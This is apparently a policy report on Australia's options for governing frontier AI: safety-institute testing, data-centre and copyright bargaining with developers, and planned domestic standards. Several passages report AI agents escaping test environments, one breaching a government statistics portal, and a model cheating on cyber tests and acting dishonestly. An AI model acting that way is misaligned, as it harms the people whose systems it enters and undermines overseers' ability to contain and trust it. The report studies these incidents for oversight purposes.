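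These were real improvements, but the companies wrote the accounts themselves and had little reason to list findings they had ignored. The fixes were also to filters and ordinary software, which made the product safer without necessarily changing the underlying model, so they would not restrict someone who stole the weights.

There is less evidence that a government test has changed how a developer trains its models. After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and added a classifier to detect attempts to escape. AISI's test was only part of the reason. Anthropic had found the three earlier incidents itself, after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look, and it had already begun overhauling its training environments in April. The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 would be the strongest evidence, but AISI cannot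 rule out that the newer model recognised the test.

The July test changed how later tests are run. AISI (2026) now says an evaluation environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, then resumed them with conditions for anyone who tests such models with reduced safeguards. Those testers should keep the environment off the internet by default, try to break out of it beforehand, check that the task has a solution, specify what is off limits, and monitor every run live. If a test of an unreleased model needs internet access, they must determine with Anthropic whether they can reliably stop a run that goes wrong.

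These rules are sensible, and several address mistakes that AISI had made. They also give the developer a say in how outsiders test its models, and a new institute will have to pay for the equipment and staff needed to follow them.

### Whether testers can afford to offend a developer

An institute that depends on voluntary access has a reason to avoid offending the developer that grants it. It could tone down a finding, delay it, or choose tests that are unlikely to produce embarrassing results. Outsiders would find it almost impossible to detect that choice of tests.

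About a month after the incident report, it became known that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. This gives the worry some support, though the timing doesn't prove that the report led to the decision. The October study of eight models includes Mythos 5.1, with its cyber filters off and its full reasoning visible, so AISI did eventually get the model, but too late to warn anyone before the release.

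The main reply is that AISI has published findings that reflect badly on developers' models. It named Mythos 5 as the worst of the models it tested, gave the figures, and rejected the explanation that the model had made an honest mistake. A separate AISI analysis of cyber tests found that every model had sometimes tried to cheat. Anthropic kept cooperating on the investigation and, in its October assessment, judged the model's conduct severely dishonest.

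This is good evidence that AISI will publish unwelcome results, at least about an incident that GitHub and the affected people already knew of. It is weaker evidence that AISI would publish findings from a pre-release test that outsiders don't know about. AISI and Anthropic also discussed their results during the investigation and agreed on who could read the unredacted transcripts. Some redaction was needed to protect the people the model targeted, but readers can't check what else was redacted. It helps that AISI has arranged for METR to review the transcripts independently.

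A government can reduce the problem by writing a right to publish into the agreement before the first test, when no particular result is at stake. It can also make testing compulsory. The Australian proposals of November 2026 include third-party evaluation of models, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. A tester with legal backing would depend less on the company's goodwill, although it would still want the company's engineers to answer its questions.

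### Australia's institute

Australia's AI Safety Institute has about A$7.5 million a year. Merchant converts the UK's £66 million to A$132 million, nearly 18 times as much, and Canada's C$10 million to A$11 million. The UK spends roughly seven times as much per person as Australia. If one specialist costs A$250,000 a year with overheads (an invented but plausible figure), the Australian budget would pay for 30 people and leave nothing for computing. AISI needed more than 5,000 simulated runs, many of them very long, for the October study alone.

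There is little public information about the institute's staff. In September 2026 Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary in the industry department, told a parliamentary hearing that the institute had hired Australians back from Silicon Valley, according to Information Age. That is encouraging, because few people can do this work and they are expensive to hire. The institute does not appear to have published a test of a frontier model.

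At the same hearing, Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, said the agency was learning about abnormal AI behaviour "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations". The agency can already use the most advanced models available, but it evidently has no reliable way to find out when one of them behaves abnormally elsewhere. Early access to models would not by itself solve this problem.

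#### What the agreement with the UK can supply

Middle powers can save time by learning from the UK. In May 2026 the Australian Government published an overview of its MOU with the UK on AI safety and security. The two countries aim to share information on new capabilities, new risks and good testing practice, do joint research, and support the international network of institutes.

This could save Australia a lot of time. AISI has already built the 100 hacking scenarios, the simulator and the methods for reading thousands of transcripts, and it has learned, with some difficulty, how to contain an agent. But the overview doesn't mention access to models. Australia still needs its own arrangements with the developers, because AISI cannot simply pass on a model that a developer has lent it, and confidentiality terms may stop it from sharing the results of a test before release.

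#### A narrow mission or a broad one

Merchant wants the institute to concentrate on national security tests that draw on secret intelligence, because she thinks a broad mandate would duplicate work the United States can get elsewhere. She argues that the institute could work more easily with specialists from the Signals Directorate's REDSPICE programme than with a traditional intelligence team, because part of the programme deliberately operates below top secret. She wants both the technology deal with Washington and the MOUs with developers to mention this testing explicitly.

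She judges the mission by how much leverage it gives Australia. The case for a broader mission is based on what Australians need to know. The OpenAI agent that got into the Medicare statistics portal was not a foreign adversary's weapon, so an institute that looked only for such weapons might have had nothing to tell Australians about it. Hospitals, schools and most members of parliament can't read classified results. The planned regulator will need someone who can judge whether a company's outside evaluation is any good. The Microsoft MOU also includes work on companion chatbots, which has little to do with cyber defence.

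The AISI case suggests that the two missions overlap more than the argument implies. A routine test of hacking skills produced a finding about deception and disregard for limits, which matters to anyone who gives an agent a long task. If AISI had classified the results, Australian companies using these models would not have learned of them.

Merchant is right that A$7.5 million is too little to fund even a small copy of AISI. The Australian institute could limit its own laboratory work and rely on the UK for much of the rest. It could repeat British tests on the model versions sold in Australia and explain the results to the regulator and the public. This would require only ordinary access to the models and a few good people. Original research on the wider risks would need a larger budget.

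## Bargaining with data centre sites, energy and copyright

An AI developer that wants to build in Australia needs land, planning approval and a lot of electricity. If it wants to train models there, it also needs to know whether it can lawfully copy the books, songs and articles in its training data. Australian governments influence all of these, so they have something to bargain with. By December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both arranged to use Australian data centres, but neither had agreed to train a frontier model in one.

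### Why training may give a host more influence than inference

The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* (2026) likens a training centre to a fuel refinery and an inference centre to a petrol station. Australia is mostly attracting inference centres. A developer can send an Australian customer's request to Sydney, Singapore or Oregon, and redirect it within seconds if one site fails. A training run is harder to move once it has started. It occupies a very large number of linked chips for weeks or months, and a long interruption may let a competitor get ahead.

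A country that hosts training could also have government testers examine the newest model at the site before any customer can use it. Developers also test unreleased agents, and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July began in such a test. If an agent escaped from a data centre in Queensland, Australian police and courts would have clearer authority than if it escaped from one in Texas.

Hosting a data centre does not, however, let the government examine the model being trained there. An inspector would see only racks of servers, and the engineers in charge of the training run might be in San Francisco. The developer could also send the finished model abroad quickly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under half an hour. Australia therefore has to secure whatever it wants from the model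 by contract or law.

### The September hearing

Officials from five federal bodies made the government's case for local training to the parliamentary committee on AI on 18 September 2026. Information Age reported that they wanted "access and influence" over the leading systems. The officials meant different things by that phrase.

Abigail Bradshaw of the Signals Directorate said her agency's access to the best models was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States", and that hosting models in Australia would make that access more resilient. She considered Anthropic's and OpenAI's models "several leagues ahead" of their competitors, and called access to frontier models urgent. She suggested that Australia could force companies to provide their newest models early, so that the government could test them and propose safety improvements. She also said local training would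 help keep technical experts in the country and help her agency protect infrastructure as the economy came to depend on AI.

Four days earlier, Bradshaw had told a summit that Australia had a formal early warning system for cyber threats but not for AI threats, according to Xinhua's *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026). Early access to models would provide part of an early warning system for AI.

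Chris Crozier, the chief AI and information officer at the Department of Defence, was more worried about losing a service in wartime. He said Defence couldn't work with technology based offshore, "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off". He also mentioned information leaks. Defence wants the computing power, the software, the data and the decision-making in Australia.

Cameron Gifford, from the prime minister's department, expected, for example, that police would have easier discussions with a company about life-threatening misuse of its product if it trained models in Australia. Helen Wilson, from the industry department, hoped that training models there would bring Australian specialists home.

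Speaking for the Attorney-General's Department, which runs the government's copyright consultation, Jenna Priestley called copyright the developers' "key concern". She said that Australian rights holders currently have little control over the use of their work in AI training and receive little payment for it, and that the government would have more leverage over those conditions if the training took place in Australia.

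Local training would meet only some of these needs. Crozier is concerned with where a finished model runs and who can switch it off. A model trained in Texas would satisfy him if it ran on Defence's own machines, but a training centre in Queensland would not if the developer could shut it down from California. Much the same applies to Bradshaw's point about resilience. Her proposal for early testing is a better argument for local training, because the host country has the model on its soil before release. Gifford's argument would apply to any large operation that a company did not want to lose.

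In The Queenslander's *Caution on copyright changes as Claude comes to town* (2026), Toby Walsh said there was "absolutely no benefit" to national security in letting an overseas company train its models in Australia. James Paterson, a senior Liberal, had warned that Australia could miss out on security benefits if it was slow to regulate. Walsh is probably right if a training centre comes without conditions. If the conditions included early testing of models, that would be a real benefit, though Australia might get some of it without hosting anything. The planned safety law would require independent evaluation of models anyway, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Hosting would then mainly give Australia earlier access to the models and give the company more to lose in Australia.

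Some Australian technology firms raised another objection, telling a Senate committee in October that the government should build domestic AI capability from the ground up and not rely solely on American companies training models in Australia. Hendry (2026), in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*, reports that they even wanted the government to bypass free trade agreements, if necessary, to buy from local suppliers. The firms would profit from such a policy, and none of them can supply a frontier model. But they could use Australian computing power if a deal with a developer set some aside.

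### What a host could ask for

The parliamentary committee's final report supports local training but recommends conditions for the companies that do it, according to Telecompaper. The committee has recommended early access and reserved computing capacity. A host could also ask for incident reports and equal treatment when new models come out.

| Request | Cost to the developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
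| Early access for testing | Staff time and some risk of leaks | The developer can finish the model at another site |
| Incident reports | Low, apart from legal liability | A condition on one site may not cover incidents elsewhere |
| Reserved computing capacity | Lost income from the chips | The chips age, and may come without a model to run on them |
| Equal release for Australian customers | Slower service elsewhere when capacity is short | A US order can override it |

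Australia should not have to concede much to get incident reports. OpenAI's Jason Kwon told the committee in October that the company would support mandatory reporting, according to Xinhua, and the government plans to legislate for it anyway. The standards as announced in November do not cover reserved capacity or equal release, so Australia would do better to use its bargaining power on those.

Even a small share of a large site would be useful. In the 2.16-gigawatt Queensland project where Anthropic has leased space, 2% would be about 43 megawatts, enough to run more than 20,000 advanced chips if each needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. The agreement would also have to let Australia run the developer's models on those chips and keep them running if the connection to the United States failed. Otherwise the government could use the chips only for open-weight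 models or its own software.

Australia can offer developers quick approval for data centres, which may be worth more to them than a subsidy. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* lists faster approvals for data centres among the commitments in the government's July package. But if every project that meets the general standards qualifies, the government will find it harder to ask one developer for something extra in return.

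### How copyright became part of the bargain

Training involves copying, and Australian copyright law applies to copies made in Australia. A text and data mining exception would let developers train on protected works without permission. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, raised the idea in 2025. Creative and media industries objected strongly, and Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled it out that October.

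Her decision made Australia a risky place to train AI models, but it did not keep Australian works out of them, because developers can train in countries with more permissive laws. Developers therefore want the law changed before they build training centres in Australia, and creators want payment for the training on their works that developers already do abroad.

Rowland's department then consulted on three alternatives, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty*. Under a statutory licence, developers could use protected works in return for set payments. Under a collective licence, a body such as the Copyright Agency, which represents authors, publishers and visual artists, would license many people's work together. The third option was to keep the existing system, in which each owner negotiates and can refuse.

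#### Anthropic's US$15 billion plan

In March and April 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met politicians, financiers and data centre developers in Australia. The Lawyer Mag's *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* reports that he was looking for a second training base. He had asked to see Treasurer Jim Chalmers about barriers to training, "particularly copyright reform", according to briefing notes that the government released in July, quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow* (2026).

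Treasury's brief for the meeting valued Anthropic's proposed investment in model development and related infrastructure at US$15 billion (A$21.6 billion) and described it as "contingent on clarity of copyright settings". According to the brief, Anthropic wanted certainty about what it might owe and a way to deal with the "long tail" of small rights holders who are hard to find and license one by one, but it had not asked for an outright exemption. The long tail is a real obstacle. If it cost A$200 (an invented figure) to trace and sign up each owner, a million owners would cost A$200 million before any of them was paid.

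Treasury also doubted Anthropic's argument that training is "highly transformative" and therefore fair use under American law, pointing out that US courts had not settled the matter. It estimated that there had been 81 American lawsuits over AI and copyright by February 2026. In Anthropic's own case, the judge found that training on lawfully acquired books did not breach copyright, but that using pirated copies did. The company settled for US$1.5 billion, or about US$3,000 for each of 500,000 books.

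#### The alleged A$50 billion offer

In late June the independent senator David Pocock, acting on a tip-off, described a proposal to trade a copyright exemption for at least A$50 billion of data centres and about A$350 million a year for creators, and called it the "ultimate dirty deal". The government rejected his account as inaccurate. The Next Web's *Australia’s AI copyright fight now has a datacentre price tag* presents the proposal as an industry push, while The Lawyer Mag describes an allegation that the cabinet was considering it. An industry proposal would not by itself show that any minister intended to accept the terms.

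There is good evidence that companies made some proposal of this kind, but much weaker evidence that ministers were ready to agree. The Australian Financial Review reported that developers would pay into a creators' fund each year and invest tens of billions in data centres in exchange for an exemption. It later reported that Anthropic was seeking a similar deal.

The alleged payment to creators was small beside the investment, at 0.7% of A$50 billion a year. At the exchange rate in the Treasury story, Anthropic's American settlement would equal about six years of the fund, and it covered only books. But the settlement was compensation for piracy, so it is a poor guide to the price of a licence.

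Creators' bodies objected to the form of the payment as well as the amount. Josephine Johnston, head of the Copyright Agency, argued that a fund would make creators' income depend on the priorities of future governments and the generosity of technology companies. Michael Miller of News Corp Australasia wanted developers to negotiate directly with the owners of the material. Eighteen media and creative organisations had signed a joint statement in May opposing any weakening of copyright and arguing that licensing deals were already proving workable in news, music and publishing.

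The proposal also exposed a split in the government. Industry minister Tim Ayres and assistant minister Andrew Charlton were more receptive to the investment, while Rowland and Tony Burke, the arts minister, were more protective of creators. Ayres argued in the prime minister's July announcement that securing AI investment would let Australians shape the technology's future. Charlton told the September summit that he would not leave AI rules to the companies or the superpowers. Ed Husic, a former industry minister, thought the government was moving too fast. "We have negotiating leverage here," he said, warning against a purchase the country might regret.

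#### OpenAI's refusal and the leaked options

In mid-September Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's head of global policy, met Australian officials and reportedly said the company "isn't ready" to discuss local training unless negotiations could get past copyright. Mediaweek's *OpenAI’s Australian AI pitch comes with a copyright catch* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the law changed before it would consider training in Australia.

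Dean Ormston, who runs the music licensing body APRA AMCOS, replied that money conditional on a country rewriting its property law "is not investment". He welcomed local training if developers paid for licences, and invited them to negotiate a price. APRA AMCOS says no major AI platform has asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. This is consistent with the joint statement's claim that licensing works, because many of the best-known licensing deals are with foreign publishers.

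On 15 September Pocock tabled confidential consultation documents titled "AI on Australian Terms". They contained two options, described in Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026):

- Developers that had made financial deals with enough rights companies could train on any Australian material that its owners had not protected.
- Developers would sign deals with collecting societies and similar organisations, which would also license the work of people in the same industry who were not members.

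Under either option, creators who wanted to keep their work out of training would have to "digitally protect" it. The documents listed compensation, control and certainty as principles.

Michaelia Cash, the shadow attorney-general, called this "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". She was largely right about permission, since songwriters who had not signed an agreement or protected their work would lose the right to refuse. The government could fairly answer that both of its options required payment, which an ordinary exception does not. The first option would still put small creators in a weak position, because deals between developers and large publishers could give developers access to everyone else's work. Jennifer Mills, chair of the Australian Society of Authors, says writers earn an average of A$18,000 a year from their work, so few could afford to enforce an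 opt-out against a large company.

#### Anthropic signs a lease anyway

In the same week, Anthropic signed its Queensland lease, for part of a proposed A$32 billion data centre complex. The Singaporean developer Zerra DC plans to build the complex in the Western Downs, more than 200 kilometres west of Brisbane, but the local council had not yet approved it. Anthropic will probably use its part to run Claude for customers, and will probably train models there only if copyright law changes.

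OpenAI had already agreed in 2025 to become the first major customer of a large AI data centre that NEXTDC plans to build. Neither company made its deal conditional on a new copyright law, which suggests that Australia can attract inference computing without changing the law. Before the government changes copyright law in return for an announced investment, it should ask how much of the money would come anyway.

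#### Where the dispute stands in December 2026

The parliamentary committee's October letter urged the government to change copyright settings so that creators would keep control of their work and be paid. Labor and Liberal members agreed on the text. Pocock, however, said that an adviser to the prime minister had marked up a draft before the committee sent it. The markings included suggested changes and the word "fine" beside some passages, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). The committee's two leaders insisted that it worked independently.

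The final report, tabled on 24 November, calls on the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid by companies that train large language models in Australia. It also calls for strong penalties for companies that don't comply and more transparency about training data. But Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, notes that the report does not explain how the payments would work, and that it tries to strengthen copyright while keeping Australia attractive to AI investors. In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*, the music body APRA AMCOS welcomed the finding that creators must keep control.

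The dispute may also go to court. On 20 November Shine Lawyers began investigating a class action and is considering claims against OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic. Bansal points out that a payment scheme assumes developers can train their models if they pay, while claimants in a class action would argue that the developers needed consent. The claimants may struggle to show that the copying took place in Australia, since the developers trained their models elsewhere.

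The exception that Rowland ruled out remains officially excluded, and Parliament has not passed a replacement. The government is still consulting, and Bansal expects draft legislation in early 2027.

### A permit for training and a fund for creators

Good Ancestors, an Australian policy organisation, has proposed a way around the deadlock. Its chief executive set it out in June on The Strategist, the website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. A company that trained in Australia would buy a permit, let Australian rights holders opt out, meet the government's data centre expectations and accept other conditions in the national interest. In return, it would get legal certainty on copyright and help getting electricity quickly.

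The permit fee would go into general government revenue. A separate public fund would pay creators, on the model of the Public Lending Right, which compensates Australian authors and publishers for sales they lose to libraries. Separating the two would let the government pay creators without first working out whose work is in which dataset.

The proposal rests on two practical objections to ordinary licensing. First, no available combination of licences covers enough material for large-scale training. Second, frontier models are trained on works from around the world, so a developer could sign every Australian licence on offer and still be sued by an owner it had failed to find. The permit would not allow companies to bypass paywalls, so publishers could keep selling access to protected archives.

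Good Ancestors calls the permit the opposite of a text and data mining exception, because companies would have to pay and accept conditions. But for an author who objects, the two are similar because both allow training by default. The fund is also open to Johnston's criticism, because a future government could keep the fee and cut the payments. An opt-out for Australians only might also conflict with copyright treaties, which generally require a country to treat foreign authors no worse than its own.

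The Strategist article also argues that the permit gives Australia leverage because companies value access to the Australian market. This seems mistaken, because a developer that trains in Texas could still sell in Australia without a permit. What Australia can demand in exchange for the permit depends on how much better it is as a training site than Canada or Japan, the alternatives the article names. Japan already has copyright law that suits AI developers.

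Even so, the permit has an advantage over a general change in the law, because it would protect only companies that trained in Australia and kept to the conditions. Walsh suspects that developers care less about training in Australia than about the precedent that a change in its copyright law would set, and he calls the country "quite a cheap place to lobby". A general exception would give them that precedent even if they never built anything there.

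### Does the host's position improve after construction?

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how deals between governments and foreign investors change over time. Before a company builds a mine, it can go elsewhere, so the government offers generous terms. Once the mine is built, the company can't move it, so the government can raise taxes or add conditions. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. In Chile's copper industry, a standard example, foreign companies invested heavily in the mines, and the state gradually took a larger share of the profits before nationalising the mines in 1971.

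Suppose a developer plans a A$20 billion training centre in Australia, with A$6 billion for the building and power connection and A$14 billion for chips (all figures in this example are invented). Over 20 years the site is worth A$2 billion more to the developer than its best alternative in Canada. If the developer leaves soon after opening, it loses the building and half the value of the chips. After five years the building has lost a quarter of its value and the old chips are worth nothing.

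| Stage | Site advantage lost | Building and power lost | Chip value lost | Total cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | A$2bn | 0 | 0 | A$2bn |
| Just after opening | A$2bn | A$6bn | A$7bn | A$15bn |
| Year five, before new chips | A$1.5bn | A$4.5bn | 0 | A$6bn |
| Year five, after new chips | A$1.5bn | A$4.5bn | A$7bn | A$13bn |

Before construction, Australia can't ask for terms that would cost the developer more than A$2 billion. Just after the data centre opens, the developer would accept terms costing up to A$15 billion rather than leave. So far the example follows Vernon, but the amount the developer would accept falls again as the chips age. Nvidia now releases new AI chips about once a year, and large cloud providers typically write off servers over five or six years. A mine may produce for decades with the same basic equipment, whereas the developer has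 to decide every few years whether to invest again.

The developer can threaten to stop upgrading the site. If world computing capacity kept growing at its recent rate, the share held by a site that went five years without an upgrade would shrink by a factor of nearly 400. The developer could also keep using the site for inference and start its next training run in Canada. Stephen Kobrin tested Vernon's idea on manufacturing in developing countries in 1987 and found little evidence of the pattern there. Host governments do worse when they depend on a company for new technology, and AI fits that description well.

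The host's position is weaker still when the developer rents its data centre. Zerra plans to build the Queensland complex, and Anthropic is a tenant. If Anthropic left the centre in the example just after it opened, the landlord would bear the A$6 billion loss on the building and power connection. Anthropic would lose A$9 billion plus any rent it still owed, or less if another company owned the chips. OpenAI has similar protection because NEXTDC owns the building.

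A government that seized the data centre would gain much less than Chile did by nationalising its copper mines. Chile could sell the copper, but an AI developer could delete its model weights remotely, leaving the government with only ageing chips. The US government might also retaliate, and other investors would become more wary.

Electricity is the best reason to think a host keeps some leverage. If grid connections remain scarce, a site with two gigawatts of power may become more valuable as its first chips wear out, and the developer will want to keep it. Australia could use this by approving a large project in stages, perhaps 500 megawatts first and more once the developer had delivered the promised access and capacity. Australia should also define its reserved share as a percentage of the site's current computing power, because reserving a fixed number of chips could leave it with the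 oldest ones.

Copyright calls for more caution because a concession there is hard to take back. Even if Parliament repeals an exception, a developer can't easily remove particular books from a model already trained on them. If Australia changes the law first and waits for the data centres, it will have made a commitment it can't fully reverse before they are built. A permit that takes effect only when training begins in Australia would reduce that risk.

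### What the United Arab Emirates received

The Emirates made a much larger trade in May 2025, when they and the United States announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company close to the ruling family, was to build it. The first project was Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt centre that OpenAI and Oracle would operate, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The Emirates offered land, energy and large sums of money. They also agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates, and to align their security rules with American ones.

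The Emirates' main gain was permission to import chips. Press reports at the time described a preliminary understanding covering up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies building data centres there. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports to G42 equivalent to as many as 35,000 top-end Nvidia chips, about a third of the company's reported yearly share. Washington issued the licences in batches, which let it check how the Emirates behaved before approving more.

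The Emirates therefore secured a large amount of computing power, some of it under local control. OpenAI also promised to make ChatGPT available nationwide. But the announced terms did not guarantee that the Emirates would get new models on the same day as American users, nor did they guarantee early access for government testers or incident reports. Hosting the campus also did not exempt the Emirates from the June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

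The Emirates also show how Vernon's bargain can work against a host. G42 was paying for buildings it could not move, and it needed a new American licence for each batch of chips to fill them. Australia has less money to offer, but it is a close American ally and has not had to use its bargaining power to get permission to import chips, so it can ask for access to models instead.

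## Keeping domestic law alongside the agreements

Australia has changed course twice on whether to bind AI developers by law. It proposed compulsory rules in September 2024, set them aside in December 2025, and announced new ones in July 2026, at first mainly for data centres. In November, after learning that an OpenAI agent had breached the Medicare statistics portal, it added requirements covering the models themselves.

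### From guardrails to standards

The 2024 proposal would have imposed ten mandatory guardrails on AI in high-risk settings. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) gave the public four weeks to comment and offered companies a voluntary safety standard in the meantime. Developers would have needed risk-management plans, testing, a way to handle complaints and third-party assessments, according to Region (2025), a Canberra news outlet. The proposals paper also treated the most capable general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves, because nobody can foresee all their uses. The guardrails could therefore have covered the same models that Australia now wants to regulate.

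Large technology companies objected to the guardrails, and the Productivity Commission suggested putting them on hold. The National AI Plan of December 2025 did this. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* instead describes an approach that relies on existing laws and adds targeted new ones where needed.

Consumer law already forbids misleading conduct, so it covers a chatbot that misleads a shopper. Existing law is less suited to an agent that escapes from a training run in California. For example, the Privacy Act requires the organisation that held the data, not the developer whose agent took it, to report a data breach.

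The plan also promised national principles for data centres, which became the Expectations of March 2026. On 15 July Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that standards based on them would be compulsory, and set up the Office of AI in his own department to coordinate the work. *Australia's AI Strategy Is Australia*, from the newsletter Hybrid Horizons, points out that national standards are partly meant to stop the states bidding against each other for projects. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says the states also approve data centres in different ways. The firm found it unclear how the Office of AI would work with the AI Safety Institute.

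### What the standards cover

The July announcement was about the physical effects of large data centres. Their operators would have to:

- underwrite their own new power supply, and put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out;
- cut their power use when the grid needs it;
- pay their full share of the cost of connecting to the grid;
- use as little water as possible, and pay for any extra water infrastructure.

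Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia tells AI data centres to put back more power*, considers the energy rule heavier than anything large cloud providers face in Europe or the United States. By a rough calculation, a 1-gigawatt data centre running at 90% of capacity uses about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. Generating that much from solar farms that average a quarter of their maximum output would take about 3.6 gigawatts of panels. But if the rule counts energy over a year, the operator could comply and still draw a full gigawatt from other power stations every night. Hybrid Horizons therefore wants the new supply to match a data centre's continuous load.

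The rules would apply to large sites. The proposed threshold is 30 megawatts, according to Mills (2026) in *Data Center Rules Proposed for Sites Above 30MW*. The Queensland complex where Anthropic has leased space is 72 times that size. Albanese has also said the rules will cover only new proposals. This leaves a gap for campuses built in stages, because a company could argue that a later stage belongs to a project approved before the rules existed.

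#### Duties on the models

The July list contained no duty to test a model or report what it does. By October the government was also consulting on frontier model safety, according to *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (International Business Times, 2026). *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists six requirements that Albanese announced on 10 November. Developers would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, identify and reduce major risks, report cybersecurity incidents, allow independent assessment of their models, publish their safety frameworks, and adapt as the rules change.

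As now planned, the standards would apply to the models themselves. They would bring back much of the 2024 plan, including risk management and outside assessment, but the six requirements do not include complaint mechanisms. The new duties also cover incident reports and model testing, which the Anthropic MOU does not cover.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments and a new regulator would impose the penalties. The government is also considering criminal law options, including an offence of failing to prevent harm, which would apply if a company's model caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Australia already has an offence of this type for foreign bribery. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm, and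 such intent would be very difficult to prove when an agent acted on its own.

None of this was law in early December 2026. The government plans to introduce the legislation in early 2027, and reports of the announcement give no figure for the penalties. The prime minister went further than PM&C's *Rapid review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which followed the Medicare breach and recommends only that the government "consider" compulsory reporting with deadlines.

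### How a law helps a negotiator

A company is more willing to accept terms if it expects something worse without them. Suppose a developer thinks a reporting law would cost it A$10 million a year and that Parliament has a 40% chance of passing one (both figures are invented). It would accept a voluntary agreement costing up to A$4 million a year if signing ensured that Parliament wouldn't pass the law.

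The developer signs to avoid legislation, so the government can get the agreement only by giving up the law. If Parliament is going to legislate anyway, the developer needs another reason to sign, such as quicker approval for its data centre.

Australia has already tried the first kind of bargain. In 2021 Parliament passed the News Media Bargaining Code, which let the Treasurer force designated platforms into arbitration with news publishers. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week, until the government agreed to amendments. Google and Facebook (now Meta) then made more than 30 deals with publishers, and the Treasurer designated neither company. The threat of designation had led both to pay, but in 2024 Meta decided it was better off not paying and announced that it would not renew its deals.

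A law also protects the companies that sign. When Anthropic and Microsoft accepted the Expectations in April 2026, a competitor could have built more cheaply by ignoring the Expectations. Compulsory standards would remove that advantage, so companies that have already agreed have a reason to support such standards.

Foreign investment approvals are a more direct form of pressure, because the Treasurer can attach conditions to them and investors that breach those conditions face penalties. Gilbert + Tobin cite a newspaper report that the government was considering building the Expectations into foreign investment reviews. If it does, a promise Anthropic made in an unenforceable MOU could become a condition that a court will enforce, at least for the foreign company that builds the site.

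#### The half that stays voluntary

Some of the Expectations are meant to limit a data centre's costs to the public, such as higher power bills, while others are meant to benefit Australia. For example, providers of large-scale computing power are expected to open it to startups, researchers, small businesses and not-for-profits "on favourable terms", and large investors are expected to base engineers and researchers in the country.

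Hybrid Horizons observes that only the costs are being written into law. When an interviewer asked Albanese whether the new standards would be compulsory, he said yes, but his examples were energy, transmission costs, water and location. The data centre industry's main association has questioned whether the government should help set commercial terms between providers and researchers.

Charlton has compared data centres with Australia's gas boom, saying "We let the boom set the terms". A policy of reserving some gas for Australians arrived roughly a decade late. Hybrid Horizons proposes a similar rule for computing power. Companies above a certain size would reserve some capacity for Australian users if they control the chips, or pay a levy towards computing credits if they don't.

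Computing access is harder to standardise than water use, because a tenant, a landlord and a cloud provider control different things. The government could leave the details to negotiation, provided the law lets it refuse or delay a project that offers too little access.

### Whether partnership weakens the law

Regulatory capture happens when officials who are supposed to regulate an industry come to serve its interests. Critics of the agreements can point to some evidence of this in the department's released papers, which show that officials consulted Anthropic on the Expectations while negotiating an MOU in which the company would agree to follow them.

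The usual reply is that governments consult affected firms before making almost any rule. Officials need the companies' figures on how much power a data centre uses and how quickly it can reduce that use. The MOU also rules out preferential treatment for Anthropic in regulatory decisions. And the Expectations included the favourable-terms clause despite the consultation.

The reply is good but incomplete, because the papers do not show what Anthropic asked for or whether officials changed the text as a result. The company may not have needed many changes. According to the ministers' brief for the Amodei meeting, Anthropic had already promised in the United States to pay its share of generation and transmission costs, and it extended that promise to Australia. Publishing companies' comments alongside each draft would let outsiders judge the companies' influence and would take the government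 little effort.

The evidence that the hope of investment affected the law is stronger. In a July speech quoted in Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*, Albanese said the government would not try to legislate for every risk, because that could mean "Australia missing out on investment altogether". The government dropped the guardrails four months before the first MOU, so the MOU cannot explain their removal. Business objections and the government's wish for investment explain it better, and the MOU probably has some of the same causes.

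The Medicare breach then pushed policy the other way. The government announced tougher rules for Anthropic and Microsoft, despite its MOUs with them, and for OpenAI, with which it had none. Australia might not have proposed duties on models so soon if OpenAI's agent had not entered the portal.

#### Conflicts still to come

The same companies will help to shape the details. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offered to work with the government on how developers identify, disclose and respond to incidents. According to So, it will also work with the government on drafting the legislation. Officials should hear from OpenAI because it knows better than anyone why its report was late, but they should be more careful about letting it define what counts as an incident.

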